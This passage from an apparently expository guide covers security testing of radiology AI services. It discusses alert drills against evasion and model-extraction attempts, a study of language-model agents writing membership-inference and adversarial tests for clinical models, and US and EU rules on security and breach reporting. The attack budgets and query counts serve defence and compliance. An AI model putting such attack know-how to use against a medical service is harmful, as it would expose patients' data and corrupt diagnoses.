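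Radiology images would be even harder for this tool to assess, because general vision-language models are poor at telling similar categories apart. If one labeled every picture "a chest X-ray", the score would be low however much the model under test had leaked. None of the four measures checks whether a picture resembles a particular patient, so the vendor would still need the comparison model.

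### Rehearsing an alert

The alert drill has to run on the live service, because staff will not react normally to alerts from a test system. A manager approves it, the analysts on duty don't know the date, and the test accounts' results never enter a patient's record. Testers use one account to search for an altered scan that fools the model, and ten others to try to copy the model slowly. They record when the first alert appeared, when a person looked at it, when the credentials stopped working, and how many answers they had received by then.

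Some attacks will finish before anyone reads the alert. The example service's token bucket allows an attacker 50 answers in 15 minutes, and 50 were enough for Liu's hard-label attack to succeed on more than half of the photographs. The service therefore has to hold near-duplicate queries automatically, and the drill should check that it does.

Testers should also ring the hospital's emergency contact out of hours, because a successful drill on a weekday morning is little evidence that someone would answer on a Sunday night. They should check that radiologists see "not analysed" on any scan the service holds back from analysis.

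### AI agents as testers

Many vendors and hospitals have nobody who can write these attacks, but AI agents can now write some of them. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave three language models a clinical prediction model, its patient data and a written specification for four tests. The agents had to write all the code. The tests covered small harmful changes to the input, membership inference, the distance from each record to the point where the label flips, and calibration, which is a measure of reliability rather than an attack.

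| Agent | Runs completed | API charges for 18 runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18 of 18 | $8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 of 18 | $12 |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 18 | $27 |

A run counted as complete if its results matched the reference answers within set tolerances. Claude took about 25 minutes to audit all six clinical models. In five of GPT-4o's seven failures, the agent stopped without writing its results file.

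The agents had an easier task than a radiology vendor would give them. The specification outlined the code for each test, and the clinical models used tables of either 30 measurements from breast cell samples or eight basic facts about intensive-care patients. None of the models was a neural network, and Eniolade says the tests would need changes for one. The tests did not cover extraction.

The specification also has weaknesses that an agent would reproduce even if it followed the specification perfectly. It combines the four results into a score out of 100, with membership worth 25 points. A model that revealed every training patient could therefore still score 75, which the scheme rates "conditional" rather than "not recommended". All six clinical models scored at least 0.965 out of 1 for resistance on the membership test, but the test measures average accuracy, so these scores do not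 measure the risk to the few most vulnerable patients. Two clinical models had perfect scores against altered inputs, but Eniolade could not tell whether they were robust or whether the substitute model had guided the attack poorly.

An attacker can run the same agents for the same few dollars, but the agents in the study had the model file and the training data. An outsider would have to query the service instead, and the label-flipping test alone can take 5,000 queries (50 starting points with up to 100 steps each), which would use up 12.5 days of the example quota. Because cheap agents remove the need for expertise in writing attacks, quotas and query audits matter more than they did when few people could write them.

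### Requirements in the United States

Radiology software that detects disease is normally a medical device. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers device software that can connect to the internet. Since March 2023, a vendor applying to market such a device has had to submit a list of its software components and a plan for handling vulnerabilities after release. The vendor must also maintain processes that keep the device and its related systems secure.

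In June 2025, the FDA expanded its guidance on device cybersecurity to cover section 524B. The guidance recommends that vendors model threats, run penetration tests and report who did the tests, how independent the testers were and what the tests covered. It is not binding, but a vendor that does not follow it must satisfy the FDA in some other way.

The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices covers these attacks more directly, listing model inversion, model theft, evasion and data leakage among the risks to address. It was issued as a draft in January 2025, so a vendor should check for a final version before each submission. The FDA can also authorise specified model updates in advance under a predetermined change control plan, and the vendor could include the membership audit and its limits in that plan.

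The HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals, and companies that handle patient data for them, to analyse risks, give each user a unique identity, authenticate users and record system activity. Encryption is "addressable", meaning an organisation may use an alternative if it documents why encryption is not reasonable.

The US health department proposed a stricter rule in January 2025. It would make encryption and multi-factor authentication compulsory with few exceptions, and require an inventory of systems, vulnerability scans every six months and a penetration test every year. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the department has moved its target date from May 2026 to July 2027. Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) adds that such dates are only estimates and the existing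 rule still applies.

A vendor preparing for the proposed rule would also have to guess at some of its standards. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) criticizes the proposal for requiring encryption to "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. A separate HIPAA rule, which GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* reviewed on 3 December 2026, adds to the confusion. It changes the Privacy Rule, not the Security Rule.

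### Requirements in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security that fits the risk, including regular tests of whether the measures work. Whether the GDPR covers the model itself depends on whether the model counts as anonymous.

In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To claim anonymity, the vendor has to show that it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the training patients from the model, or that queries could produce such data, given all the means someone could reasonably be expected to use. The Board lists membership inference and model inversion among the attacks to test, and asks for documentation.

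A good average score is weak evidence of anonymity if the audit also finds patients whom an attacker could identify almost every time. The opinion takes account of who can reach a model and how, so the vendor could argue that callers see only coarse answers, work under contract and must already have a patient's scan. This argument fails if the model file is public. A vendor that can't show anonymity should treat the model as personal data, have a legal basis for keeping it and protect every copy properly.

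Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Radiology software is high-risk if it needs an outside body's approval under EU medical device law, as most diagnostic software does. Where appropriate, providers of high-risk systems must take measures against poisoned training data, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality, but the article sets no pass mark for these measures.

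These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, and the law firm CMS gives 2 August 2028 as the new start date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment also clarified the grace period for earlier systems. Under that provision, a system already on the market generally comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly, so a vendor should record how much each retraining changes the model.

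The position could change again before 2028. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) explains that a Commission proposal would make device law the main framework for medical AI. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported on 25 November that the European Parliament would vote on the device-law reform in December. Meanwhile, the existing Medical Device Regulation still requires software makers to follow the state of the art in information security and protect against unauthorised access.

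### Who answers for what

Each law gives the three parties different roles. The table shows the usual arrangement, though a contract or an unusual set-up can change it.

| Law | Vendor | Cloud host | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device law | Manufacturer | Supplier | User |
| HIPAA | Business associate | Business associate, as subcontractor | Covered entity |
| GDPR, for scans that hospitals submit | Processor | Sub-processor | Controller |
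| GDPR, for training the vendor's own model | Controller | Processor | Controller for the records it supplied |
| EU AI Act | Provider | Supplier | Deployer |

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor acts on the controller's instructions. The vendor is a processor for the scans that hospitals send, so it is accountable to the hospitals for them. Because it is the controller of the data used to train its model, it is directly accountable to regulators and to the patients in that data for what the model reveals.

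The cloud host is responsible for the buildings, the hardware and keeping its customers' systems separate. The vendor is responsible for the settings it chooses, so an open firewall rule is normally the vendor's fault. The hospital is responsible for its gateway, its staff accounts and the accuracy of its examination orders. One incident can involve all three, so the contract should specify who keeps which logs, how quickly each party must warn the others and who may authorise tests.

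In RSNA's *Medical Imaging AI Opens a Pandora's Box of Privacy-Related Risks*, the radiologist Michail Klontzas says clinical models need to be "rigorously vetted" for privacy risk and advises institutions to evaluate them before deployment. A hospital can test access and quotas, but it can't run the membership audit without the list of training patients. It should ask the vendor for the distribution of patient-level scores, not only the average, along with the attack used and the number of reference models.

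### When an attack is a reportable breach

Neither HIPAA nor the GDPR mentions membership inference, so the answer depends on their general definitions. Other incidents are easier to classify.

| Event | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital reads another's results | Presumed breach | Breach |
| A thief takes the model file | Breach only if the file contains identifiable health information | Breach if the model is not anonymous |
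| A competitor copies the model using its own scans | Normally not a breach | Normally not, unless the copy reveals training patients |
| An intruder alters a scan in the PACS | Presumed breach, because the intruder had access to the scan | Breach, because unauthorised alteration counts |

How HIPAA applies to a membership test depends first on whether the training records were still protected. If the hospitals properly removed identifying details before supplying the scans, the training set falls outside HIPAA, and an inference from the model probably does too. If the vendor trained on identifiable records, revealing that somebody was a patient discloses health information. HIPAA presumes that this is a breach unless a risk assessment shows a low probability that the information was compromised. The assessment covers what the information was, who received it, whether they actually obtained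 it and what has since reduced the risk.

The GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes a security failure that leads to unauthorised disclosure of personal data. A successful test from a stolen account meets this definition if the model is not anonymous. The case is less clear with a valid account, because the caller was allowed to send the query but not to use the answer for this purpose.

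The vendor will seldom know whether an attacker's test succeeded, because its log records the queries but not what the attacker concluded from them. A single suspicious query to a general chest X-ray model would probably not justify a notice. If someone with a stolen account submits dozens of scans that match a tuberculosis model's training data, the vendor should treat the incident as reportable unless its lawyers can document a good reason not to.

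Under the GDPR, a controller must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The controller must also tell the people affected if the risk is high. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notice to the authority only for high-risk breaches, so the vendor should check which rule is in force. HIPAA allows up to 60 days to notify patients, and a business associate has the same limit for telling the hospital. If an altered scan contributes to a serious injury, device law requires a separate safety report.

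Notifying the training patients may be difficult because the vendor often holds their scans without names. Only the hospitals that supplied the scans can identify the patients, so the supply contract should require those hospitals to keep the list linking each scan's code to a patient for as long as the model, or any successor trained on the same scans, is in use.
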